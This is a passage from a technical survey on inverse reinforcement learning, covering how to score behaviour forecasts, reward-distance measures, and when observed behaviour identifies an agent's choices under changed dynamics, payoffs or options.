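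Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits the gap in value between their best policies, even under new dynamics. The limit is the distance multiplied by 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward and K grows when the transitions chosen for computing the distance poorly cover what the two policies do. With 32 states, 4 actions and evenly spread transitions, K may have to be as large as 4,096, so the guarantee can be too loose to help. EPIC also includes transitions that can't occur, so it may depend on reward values that no data constrained. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection and proposes a distance, DARD, that takes the dynamics into account.

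STARC (standardised reward comparison) also uses the dynamics. It removes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's average reward unchanged. It then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes, a distance of 1 means the orders are opposite, 0.5 means the rewards are unrelated, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

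Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance bounds the worst-case loss of value from below as well as from above, which EPIC doesn't do. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the value lost, against 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimate was about 0.9 for a reward and a reshaped copy of it, whose true distance is zero, and 1.7 for a reward and its negative, so the estimates ranked the two pairs correctly but were inaccurate.

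A more basic problem for a forecaster who uses a soft planner is that EPIC and STARC deliberately ignore the scale of the reward, which affects the planner's forecasts. The weights behind the 40%, 31% and 2% forecasts are multiples of one another, so both measures give a distance of zero between any two of them. A perfect planner would behave identically under all three sets of weights, but the commuter doesn't plan perfectly.

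Sometimes the observer infers a set of rewards instead of one. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, say that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far such a set is from the true one. They propose pairing up the rewards in the two sets and comparing the values the paired rewards give to a policy, averaged over the states that policy visits, so their measure again compares values rather than actions.

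### Where the scores disagree

A forecast can match an agent's action in 99% of states, yet following it can earn none of the reward. For example, a walker always goes straight ahead on a footpath of 100 steps, with a narrow bridge halfway along and the only reward at the far end. The forecast is right at every step except the bridge, where it has the walker turn left into the river.

Log loss is more sensitive to this mistake, but only if the observer adds it up over the whole walk. Suppose the forecast gives the walker a 1% probability of going straight ahead on the bridge and 100% everywhere else. The average loss per step is 0.05, which looks excellent, but the total is 4.6 because the forecast gives the walker only a 1% chance of getting across.

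Ratia and colleagues found the same thing in a sailing simulator. Two methods each matched 93.91% of the expert's states, but one earned a reward of −11.76, equal to the expert's, and the other earned −416.44. They traced most of the lost reward to a few wrong actions that sailed the boat into the wind.

Suppose a driver can go to work by a north road or an equally good south road, and always goes north. A forecast that the driver will go south is wrong every morning, but the value gap is zero because the roads are equally good. The inferred reward may also be exactly right, in which case the reward distance is zero too.

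| Score | Bridge forecast | South-road forecast | Requires the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States matched | 99% | 0% (at the fork) | No |
| Path overlap | About 50% | 0% | No |
| Log loss, if the forecast is certain | Infinite | Infinite | No |
| Value gap | All the value | None | Yes |
| Reward distance | Depends on the cause of the error | Zero, if the reward is right | Yes |

Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error, though they recognise that it can be zero for two different policies when both are optimal. But a forecaster needs a score based on the agent's actual choices.

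Overall totals can also mislead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested several models on people crossing a simulated road. A simple rule based on the time to collision came closest to the overall mix of actions but was furthest from the participants' rate of successful crossings. It produced roughly the right number of forward steps, but often at the wrong moments.

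### Comparing whole plans

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), avoid predicting a single path. They ask how much the observed actions would cost an agent that had a particular goal G:

Δ = cost of the cheapest plan for G that fits the observations − cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not

If Δ is negative, the observed actions are on the best way to G. If Δ is large and positive, an agent heading for G has taken a large detour. Under the soft planner's rule for two options, the observations have probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)) given G, where β is how strongly the agent avoids extra cost.

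In the Saturday example, crossing the bridge adds 15 minutes to the trip to the gym, so Δ is 15. With β at 0.2 per minute, the probability of crossing is 4.7%, the same as before, because there are only two routes to the gym. Every route to the office crosses the bridge, so the probability for that goal is 1. When there are many routes, the two methods can give different results, because the backward pass adds up all of them, while this method uses only the fastest route that crosses the bridge and the fastest that avoids it. But this method needs only two runs of an ordinary planner for each goal.

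This comparison handles ties sensibly, because when the driver has two equally good roads, Δ is zero and going north doesn't count against the inferred destination. But it only tests whether behaviour is consistent with a goal, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the behaviour. The driver could go north on 100 mornings, consistent with the goal each time, even if the observer never predicted which road the driver would take.

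### When value and prediction agree

For a soft planner, there is a version of the value gap that does measure prediction. It includes the soft planner's bonus for randomness, so the regularised value of a policy π is:

J(π) = expected discounted sum of R(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)

The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus, and was 1 in the earlier formulas. The best policy under this measure is π\*(a | s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/τ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q\* gives the reward in terms of π\*:

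R(s, a) = V\*(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) + τ log π\*(a | s)

Now let a different policy π act, and put this expression into J(π). Each step subtracts the discounted V\* of the next state, and the following step adds it back. Only V\* at the starting state survives, and that is the value of π\* itself. What remains is the difference between log π\* and log π, which averages to a divergence:

J(π\*) − J(π) = τ/(1 − γ) × average of D(π ‖ π\*)

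The average is over the states that π visits, and earlier visits count more. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for this result, and *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends it to general state spaces.

An observer can apply the formula in two directions. If the agent is a soft planner and its true reward is known, π\* is the agent's policy and π is the forecast. The gap is then the value lost by following the forecast, and it is proportional to D(forecast ‖ agent). *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) uses the inferred reward instead, so π\* is the forecast and π is the agent's policy. The gap is then how far the agent seems to fall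 short of the best policy for the inferred reward, and it is proportional to D(agent ‖ forecast), the divergence that appears in log loss.

Using the inferred reward suits a forecaster better because it doesn't require knowing the true reward. The agent doesn't have to be a soft planner either, since the derivation only requires that the forecast came from one. The two directions can give quite different gaps. For the 2% tunnel forecast, with a single choice and τ = 1, the gap is 0.43 under the commuter's true reward and 0.95 under the inferred one.

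The formula also explains why the earlier examples stop conflicting. A soft planner rarely takes a step that would lose it a lot of reward, so a forecast that has it step into the river implies both a large loss of reward and a very improbable action. For ties, the randomness bonus separates the policies. Renard and colleagues give an example with one state and two equally rewarding actions, in which the expert takes each action half the time and the other policy always takes the same one. Both policies earn the same ordinary reward, but the regularised gap distinguishes them because the second policy gives up a bonus of τ log 2, about 0.69τ, at every step. As τ approaches zero, this bonus disappears and the problem of ties returns.

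The agreement has limits, because a small average divergence can hide a large error in a rarely visited state. If the agent spends one-thousandth of its time in some state, the divergence there can be up to a thousand times the average. To guarantee a good forecast in every state, Renard and colleagues have to assume that the expert visits all of them. Even then, their guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to bring the policies within ε of each other, compared with 1/ε² to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal. If the agent never enters a state, the gap gives no information about what it would do there.

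### What goes wrong in testing

Outside simulations, nobody knows the agent's true reward, so neither the ordinary value gap nor any distance to that reward can be calculated. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards inferred by different methods and trusting the larger clusters, where several methods reached similar answers. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption about how the agent plans, because they may then all make the same mistake. For people and animals, it is usually better to test forecasts against held-out behaviour.

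Ties also leave the forecast itself undefined. In models of very large populations, one reward may allow several equilibria. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, argue that a method must pick out a single policy to be useful for predicting behaviour. They therefore add an entropy bonus, which makes the equilibrium unique if the bonus is large enough. But a unique forecast can still be poor. A soft planner gives the north and south roads 50% each, so its log loss is 0.69 every morning for the driver who always goes north.

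A forecast may score badly because the planner failed, even if the inferred reward is correct. In large problems, the observer usually has to train a policy on the inferred reward. This training can fail, and Gleave and colleagues warn that a correct reward will then look wrong. One safeguard is to run the same planner on a reward whose best policy is already known.

Held-out cases often resemble the training cases too closely. Kim and colleagues had all their participants cross roads on the same 40 maps and held out 8 of them. They chose the 8 to be representative in difficulty and episode length, and fixed the choice before any evaluation. This is a fair test of forecasts on new maps of a familiar kind, but it doesn't test what the same people would do if the cars became faster or the road gained a footbridge. To find out whether a forecast still holds after a change, the observer has to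 hold out a whole kind of situation, such as every trip to one destination or every day with a high toll. Splitting individual steps at random gives an even weaker test, because steps from the same journey end up in both the training and held-out sets.

Finally, a score means little without something to compare it with. Behaviour cloning is the obvious baseline, since the case for inferring a reward is that it predicts better in new situations. Kim and colleagues included it, and it had the lowest log loss in both of their tasks, as they expected, because it is trained to minimise log loss. A uniform guess is another useful baseline. With five actions, its log loss is 1.61. Their best reward-based model did only slightly better on the crossing task, scoring 1.58, even though it named the right action 65% of the time, so it must have been very confident in some of its wrong predictions.

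### Shimi's complaint and proposed test

Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, looked for a way to test whether an inferred reward predicts what a particular system will do and couldn't find one. In the work Shimi found, the experimenters knew the true reward, but the inference method had no access to it. They trained a policy on the inferred reward and measured how much true reward the policy earned. Shimi objected that this tests whether the inferred reward is good for learning the task, not whether it predicts what the system will do.

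The south-road forecast shows the objection is sound, and the test Shimi described is still in use. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) trains new agents on the inferred reward and plots how much of the environment's own reward they earn. It acknowledges that such curves are less informative for poker against a random opponent, where a player who always raises can expect to win money. But the gap in the literature is narrower than Shimi thought. Ziebart and colleagues had scored forecasts against held-out taxi trips in 2008, and economists had long fitted their models using the probability those models gave to people's actual choices.

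Shimi's tentative alternative was to train many policies on the inferred reward, each from different initial conditions, and mix them to get a distribution over actions in every state. The observer would then compare this distribution with what the system does. The advantages are that this needs no true reward and that, if some training runs settle on the north road and others on the south, the mixture assigns some probability to both.

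The probabilities in the mixture are harder to justify. In an MDP, the best action in a state doesn't depend on where the journey began, so perfectly trained policies from different starting points could differ only where actions tie. Any other variation comes from incomplete training, especially in states that a run rarely reached. If nine runs out of ten find the south road, the forecast is 90% south because of the training algorithm, not the driver. Mixing separately in each state can also produce journeys that no single policy would produce. If one policy leads clockwise around a lake and another anticlockwise, a walker who draws a new policy at every step will wander back and forth. Abbeel and Ng avoided this by drawing one policy at the start and following it to the end.

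The mixture also takes the inferred reward as given. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* instead accounts for uncertainty about the reward, by averaging over the policies that follow from many rewards that all explain the observed behaviour. A forecaster would want to allow for any uncertainty about both what the agent wants and how it will plan.

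A few changes would make Shimi's test more useful. The observer could use a soft planner, which gives every action a nonzero probability, and choose starting points that weren't used to infer the reward. The observer could then score the forecast by log loss over whole journeys and compare it with a cloned policy's score on the same journeys. This would still test only new starting points. To test a forecast for a closed road or a jammed tunnel, the observer has to close the road or jam the tunnel and watch what the agent does.

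## Which forecasts the data settle when many rewards fit

A forecast can be wrong even when the observer has unlimited records and knows exactly how the agent plans, because several reward functions may explain everything the agent has done and still lead to different choices once the situation changes. We assume for now that the planner model is right, since mistakes in it cause separate errors.

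The feasible reward set consists of all rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well. If every reward in the set leads to the same forecast, the forecast is identified, and the observer doesn't need to know which reward is the agent's.

### A swap that separates two rewards

An agent starts at S. Action a leads to X and action b leads to Y. X and Y each have one exit, which ends the episode. There is no discounting. The agent's true reward is 1 for taking a and 0 for everything else. An alternative reward gives −9 for taking a and 10 for leaving X.

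Both rewards give the journey through X a total of 1 and the journey through Y a total of 0. So a perfect planner takes action a under either reward, and a soft planner takes it with the same probability under both. Observing more journeys from S would not distinguish the two rewards.

Now swap the destinations, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X.

| Reward | a before | b before | a after | b after |
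|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | −9 + 10 = 1 | 0 | −9 | 10 |

The agent still takes a under the true reward. An observer who had settled on the rival reward would forecast b with high confidence.

The rival comes from the true reward by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as adding a term built from an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state:

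R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ(X) = −10 and Φ is zero elsewhere, the agent loses 10 units of reward when it enters X and gains 10 when it leaves. The two terms from each state the agent passes through cancel, so the total depends only on where it starts and ends.

Shaping in this form leaves a perfect planner's best policies unchanged under any dynamics, a 1999 result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the charge of 10 were for arriving at X, it would move to action b after the swap, and b would again total 0. The rival instead attaches the charge to taking a. Before the swap, a always led to X, so the observer could not tell a charge for the action from a charge for the arrival.

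### How many rewards fit

For a soft planner, the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the policy also describes the whole feasible set. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can choose any number V(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then fits both the policy and those values:

R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The policy gives no direct information about V(s). With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers free.

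The feasible set for a perfect planner is larger, because the observer learns only which action is best and not by how much. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the part of this ambiguity that never affects behaviour from the part that can. In the endless, discounted problems they study, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead a perfect planner to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whatever the dynamics, because the second set is the first shifted and rescaled. Other pairs of rewards, like the two at the junction, lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another.

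After some changes to the environment, all the feasible rewards still lead to the same forecast. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that valid predictions in a changed environment require the specific reward the agent faces.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which changes these are for the economists' version of the soft planner. They assume that the observer knows the discount factor, the dynamics, the distribution of the random shocks, and the probability of every action in every state. The formula above helps to explain their results. Any two feasible rewards differ by V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for some set of numbers V. Under the old dynamics T, this difference cancels from one step to the next. If the change leaves T alone, the difference usually still cancels. If the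 dynamics change, a remainder stays behind:

γ Σ [T_new(s′ | s, a) − T_old(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

At the swapped junction, V(X) is 10 and the other values are zero. The remainder is −10 for a and +10 for b, which matches the errors in the rival's totals.

### New starting points and destinations

Forecasting is easiest when only the agent's starting state changes. Skalse and Abate call this kind of transfer trivial, because a policy that is best from every state remains best wherever the agent begins. But their proof assumes that the agent can reach every state in the original environment, so the observer has already seen what it does in each one. The forecast is then just the observed policy, and a cloned policy would predict equally well. For a state the agent has never visited, the observer still needs an assumption about the reward, such as that it depends on features of the state.

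For a new destination, the free numbers also cancel if each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting. Along any route from A to a destination d, the terms between A and d cancel, leaving V(A) − V(d). This difference is the same for every route, so it can't affect which route the agent prefers.

Suppose a commuter passes a café on the way to the office, by the river road on 6% of mornings and by the market on 2%, and never by any other road. If the café becomes the destination, a soft planner takes the river road with probability 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. The observer can get this forecast from old trips to the office without choosing among the feasible rewards. In practice, though, people seldom pass their future destinations, and an estimate based on 2% of mornings needs a long record. The method also doesn't cover routes that continue beyond the office, where the old trips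 ended. With discounting, V(d) counts for less on longer routes and no longer cancels.

### Removed and added options

Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that the data determine the forecast when an option disappears and everything else stays the same. For example, if a driver making a single choice among three roads takes them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, closing the first road means the driver will take the other two 75% and 25% of the time. The data still determine the forecast when choices have later consequences, but the calculation is more complicated.

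This depends heavily on the planner being soft. If a perfect planner always takes the first road, its choices give no information about how the other two compare, so we can't predict which it would take if the first were closed. Even with a soft planner, the forecast relies entirely on choices that the agent rarely made.

Removing an option can also remove states. If a firm may no longer enter a market, it can't be in the state of having entered last year, and the observer has to decide how to reassign the probability of reaching that state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data still identify the forecast in a common special case, where the state consists of the agent's last action and outside conditions that the agent can't influence.

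Forecasts are harder to identify when an option is added. The data identify the forecast only if the new option's payoff is a suitable combination of the existing options' payoffs, plus a known amount, and its dynamics match that combination. In the simplest case, both the new option's payoff and where it leads would have to be halfway between those of two old options. The commuter's tunnel didn't have to meet this condition because the example assumed that only minutes and euros matter.

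### Changed payoffs

If a payoff rises or falls by a known amount, all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same forecast. The observer must know the amount in the same units as the reward before fitting the model. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' examples include forecasting the effects of tuition subsidies, scrappage payments for old cars and bonuses for teachers in rural India.

The size of a ten per cent cut in a cost, by contrast, depends on how large the cost is, which the free numbers leave undetermined. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in 10 from selling equipment. The observer knows the firm's operating profits and its choice probabilities but none of these three figures. Economists commonly get round this by setting one of the three to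 zero.

The table shows the forecast probability that an inactive firm will enter when market conditions are at their worst. Without a subsidy, it is 73.0%.

| Model | Entry cost | After a subsidy of 0.9 | After a 10% cut in entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Equipment assumed worthless | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost assumed to be zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

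All three models reproduce the firm's past behaviour exactly, and checking them against the fixed subsidy would reveal nothing wrong with any of them. They differ on the 10% cut because their fitted entry costs differ. If the observer assumes the equipment is worthless, the fitted entry cost has to be negative to explain why the firm enters so readily, so a 10% cut makes entry slightly less attractive. If the observer assumes there is no fixed cost, staying active looks too profitable. Only a huge resale value can then explain why the firm ever leaves, and only a huge entry cost can explain why it doesn't always come back. Ten per cent of that entry cost is 11.35 instead of 0.9.

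Forecasts of how one group would behave with another group's payoffs usually fail for the same reason. Economists use such forecasts to ask, for example, how one generation would have worked with the next generation's preferences.

### Changed dynamics

When the dynamics change, the data generally don't determine the forecast, as two teams of economists showed in 2014. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found an important exception for models that restrict the form of the reward, as most applied models do. It applies when the state can be split into a part the agent controls, such as whether a firm is already active, and a part it doesn't, such as market prices. Each payoff must be the sum of an unknown cost, which depends only on the controlled part, and a measured return multiplied by an unknown weight. If returns vary enough, the observer can infer the weight, though not the cost, and the data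 then determine forecasts for a market with different price movements.

The simulated firm meets these requirements. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues made all three market conditions equally likely in every period, the three models in the table all forecast an 87.0% chance of entry. If a change affects how the controlled part responds to the agent's actions, the data still don't determine the forecast, except in special cases.

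Restricting the form of the reward can settle the forecast and still leave it wrong. At the junction, suppose the observer assumes that rewards depend only on places, not on actions. The agent's choice of a then implies that X has a higher reward than Y, so the observer forecasts b after the swap. Every reward of the assumed form gives that forecast, but this agent takes a again because it likes the action itself.

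### American farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also used real data to test how much the choice of restriction matters. They studied how field owners in the United States decide each year whether to plant crops, combining satellite-based records of land use with land sales, soil and slope data, and public figures on farm production and costs. The data covered 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and for 132 counties they began in 2008. In their model, the cost of planting depends on how long the field has been out of crops.

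They estimated this model in two ways. One version follows earlier work by Scott and assumes that choosing not to plant never carries a cost of its own. The other drops this assumption and uses farmland sale prices to measure V, the value of owning a field in a given state. The owners' choices alone do not determine V. Both versions account for the same planting decisions.

The two versions give the same long-run elasticity of 0.57 for a lasting rise in crop returns, so a 10% rise would increase cropland by a little under 6%. They had to agree because the change affects only the measured returns and their weight, which the data identify.

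The other forecast is for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so the farmer needs less fertiliser afterwards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues therefore represent the tax by adding a tenth of the benefit of a fallow year to the cost of replanting land that was in crops the year before. The version with Scott's assumption forecasts a 32% rise in cropland, and the version with land prices forecasts a fall half as large.

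The disagreement comes from the estimated costs. In the version with Scott's assumption, planting costs an average of 722 dollars an acre after a year of crops and 2,584 after a fallow year. A fallow year therefore seems to raise the cost of planting, so its benefit is negative, and a tenth of that benefit amounts to a subsidy of about 186 dollars for replanting. With land prices, the averages are 1,229 dollars after crops and 1,119 after a fallow year, so the same calculation gives a tax of about 11 dollars.

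The second version, which uses land prices, is more believable because it fits what farmers say fallow land is for, and a statistical test rejected Scott's assumption. But it also needs an assumption, that the price of a field equals its value to the owner, and nobody observed what farmers did after such a tax. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the data don't settle this forecast than that cropland would shrink.

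### What one environment can't guarantee

Skalse and Abate reached a broader conclusion about dynamics, which covers three models of the agent: the perfect planner, the soft planner of Ramachandran and Amir, and the maximum causal entropy planner. Under each model, however small the change in dynamics, some pair of rewards fits the same behaviour before the change but has different best policies after it, so an inferred reward is not sure to have the same best policies as the true one. The same is true of a change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes next.

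A change in the discount factor can also make the forecast wrong at the junction. Suppose the dynamics stay the same but the agent becomes less patient, so its discount factor falls from 1 to 0.8. Under the rival reward, a is now worth −9 + 0.8 × 10 = −1, so the forecast switches to b, although the agent still takes a under the true reward.

This is consistent with the economists' more encouraging results, because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every agent and every reward, while Kalouptsidi and colleagues provide a condition that an observer can check for one particular forecast. Skalse and Abate also note that their negative results may not hold if the observer can restrict the reward. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

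They suspected that small changes in the dynamics would usually do little damage, but left the question open. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that, for soft planners, a reward inferred in one environment still leads to a nearly optimal policy, though not an exactly optimal one, in another environment with close enough dynamics. The larger the rewards the observer is willing to consider, the closer the dynamics must be, because large values in the parts of the reward that behaviour leaves undetermined magnify a small change in the dynamics.

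### Watching the agent under other dynamics

The surest way to tell the two rewards at the junction apart is to swap the destinations and see how often the agent still takes *a*. A soft planner with a temperature of 1 would take *a* 73% of the time before the swap under either reward. After the swap, it would still do so 73% of the time under the true reward, but almost never under the rival. If the rate stays at 73%, the observer learns that *a* is worth 1 more than *b* and that leaving X is worth the same as leaving Y.

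Amin and Singh built a method on this idea. The observer chooses a series of environments with the same states but different dynamics, and a perfect planner acts in each. After each environment, the observer keeps only the rewards that fit all the behaviour so far. If the observer can set the dynamics at will, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to identify the reward as precisely as behaviour allows. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so the method assumes that the agent wants something. When only certain environments are available, picking the most informative one each time does almost as well as the best possible plan. Villin and colleagues also have the observer choose the dynamics.

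Amin and Singh imagine a psychologist who can rearrange a mouse's maze, but a forecaster who studies commuters has to rely on whatever changes occur in the city. Cao and colleagues showed that observing a soft planner in two environments can be enough to identify its reward up to a constant added everywhere, provided the environments' dynamics differ sufficiently. Observing it under two different discount factors can also be enough.

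Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently" into a test that a computer can run. Each environment has its own unknown value for every state, which makes 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is the same in both environments, so the formula for R must give the same answer in both. This supplies one equation for each state and action. The equations determine everything except the added constant if:

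rank of [ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ], stacked over all actions a, = 2|S| − 1

T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of unknowns the equations can determine. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35 every time, which is 2 × 18 − 1.

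An observer can't identify some rewards, no matter how many environments they see the agent in. If it sometimes rains and the agent can't influence the weather, a bonus for every rainy day changes none of the agent's choices. Rolland and colleagues proved that any such variable outside the agent's influence prevents full identification of the reward. This often doesn't matter for forecasting, because a bonus that never affects the agent's choices doesn't change what a forecaster should predict.

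They therefore derived a weaker condition for forecasting in a third environment. Stack the equations for all three environments in the same way. Every reward that fits the first two gives the right policy in the third if and only if:

rank for three environments − rank for two environments = |S|

The third environment adds |S| unknown values. The condition means that watching the agent there would determine those values but reveal nothing new about the reward. In a simulated grid with 400 states and changing wind, observing behaviour under four wind patterns was enough to forecast it under any other, although the reward remained unidentified.

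A model of a firm's investment gave a similar result. With 400 states, full identification requires a rank of 799, and two environments with different amounts of random variation in productivity gave only 552. The condition for forecasting still held for a third environment with much larger variation. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the observer could recover the weights exactly.

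Much of this literature is about several experts who share a reward but act in different environments. An observer who forecasts one commuter's behaviour from another's has to assume that the two want the same thing. Rolland and colleagues point out that their results apply equally to a single agent whose environment changes over time. The single-agent case suits forecasting better, as long as the agent's goals don't change too.

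### When the environments differ too little

The rank condition either holds or fails, and this yes-or-no result can mislead when the observer has only a finite record. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent earns 1 for each step it spends in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 25%, but one action in state 0 raises it very slightly.

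The second environment passes the rank test together with the first because the agent has some influence on where it goes. But this influence is so weak that the agent's choices hardly depend on what it wants, so a reward of −1 for state 1 explains the behaviour almost as well as the true reward of +1. In a third environment, the agent can choose between staying in state 1 and leaving it. The wrong reward predicts that the agent will usually leave, but it will usually stay.

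Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measurement, the angle between two subspaces. Each environment has its own subspace, a flat surface in the space of all rewards, made up of the reward changes that the environment can't reveal. These changes have the form V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). A change that lies in both subspaces can't be detected in either environment. If the subspaces are nearly parallel, even a small error in the recorded behaviour allows a large error in the inferred reward.

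Mathematicians describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other by a series of principal angles. The smallest is always zero here, because no environment reveals an added constant. The next one, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. Let ε̂ be the most by which the agent seems to fall short of the best policy for the inferred reward in either recorded environment. Under any new dynamics, following the forecast then loses at most:

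ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ₂/2))

C depends on the planner and on the range of rewards considered. The loss is the regularised value gap, so the guarantee covers prediction as well as performance.

The bound is weak in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, a discount factor of 0.9 and four actions, just one of its factors is 4¹², or about 17 million. The observer would need an extremely accurate fit for the bound to be useful, although the actual error may be far smaller than the bound. In a simulated grid with a north wind in one environment and an east wind in the other, stronger winds gave larger angles, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls.

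### Choosing one reward to stand for all

If the agent has acted in only one environment and the observer can't justify restricting the reward, several forecasts may remain possible. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by Lazzati and Metelli, compares ways to choose a policy anyway. Many methods pick one feasible reward, which works only if the choice is lucky. Another option is the policy that loses least under the worst feasible reward, but it can be too conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to plan with the centroid, the average of the feasible rewards.

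The feasible set has no outer limit, so an average exists only after the observer draws a boundary. The obvious choice is to let every reward lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others before the agent has done anything, because more of the rewards within those limits lead to them. They limit the values and the disadvantages of poor actions instead, which removes the bias in the original environment. After rescaling, the centroids are very simple:

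- For a perfect planner, the reward is 1 for the action the agent took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.
- For the maximum causal entropy planner, the reward is log π(a | s).
- For Ramachandran and Amir's planner, it is log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the most probable action's probability in that state.

The formulas for the soft planners assume that the agent visits every state. All the formulas reward the agent for repeating itself. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had walked a few steps to the right and stopped. They reversed the controls, so that the command for "right" moved the agent left. The policy from the centroid gave the old commands in the old places as far as possible.

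An agent that had wanted to reach the place on the right would now press "left". The centroid gives the same answer for that agent as for one that likes pressing "right", since their records are identical. At the swapped junction it predicts a, which is correct for an agent that likes a itself and wrong for one that chose a only to get to X. In effect, the centroid is behaviour cloning that also plans a way back to familiar states.

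Like the average reward in the 6-euro tunnel example, the centroid can give a definite forecast where the feasible rewards are evenly divided. Reporting the range of forecasts that the feasible rewards allow is more informative. Kalouptsidi and Souza-Rodrigues, with two other economists, extended their analysis in 2020 to forecasts that the data narrow but do not settle. At the swapped junction, the probability that a soft planner takes a can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100%. But suppose the observer has reason to believe that leaving X and leaving Y differ in reward by at most 0.25. The log-odds of a after the swap must then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the probability is between 62% and 82%.

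## What unknown beliefs and planning errors do to a forecast

In an online post, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong assumption about what a person knows leads to a wrong conclusion about what the person wants. In their example, someone walks across town to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know the opening hours has to find another reason for the trip, such as a liking for evening walks. This observer will then wrongly expect the person to walk past the café on an evening when it is open.

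We have assumed so far that the agent knows the dynamics and that the observer has the right planner model. Both assumptions affect the forecast. When the tunnel had a 1-euro toll and jammed on half of all mornings, the soft planner gave a 52% chance that a commuter who knew about the jams would take it. A commuter with the same goals who has never heard of the jams plans for a 22-minute trip, so the forecast should be 89%.

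### An agent whose beliefs are hidden

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour without knowing its beliefs. They assume the observer knows that the agent maximises a utility Y between 0 and 1, and has a record of what followed each of its decisions. The observer doesn't know the world model the agent uses to predict the results of its decisions.

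Bellot and colleagues describe the world model as a structural causal model, in which a function sets the value of each variable from other variables and hidden factors. The model gives the probability of what happens without intervention, and of what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable's value. Two models that agree completely about what happens without intervention can still disagree about the effects of intervening. Bellot and colleagues claim only that the agent behaves as if it used such a model, not that anything in particular goes on inside it.

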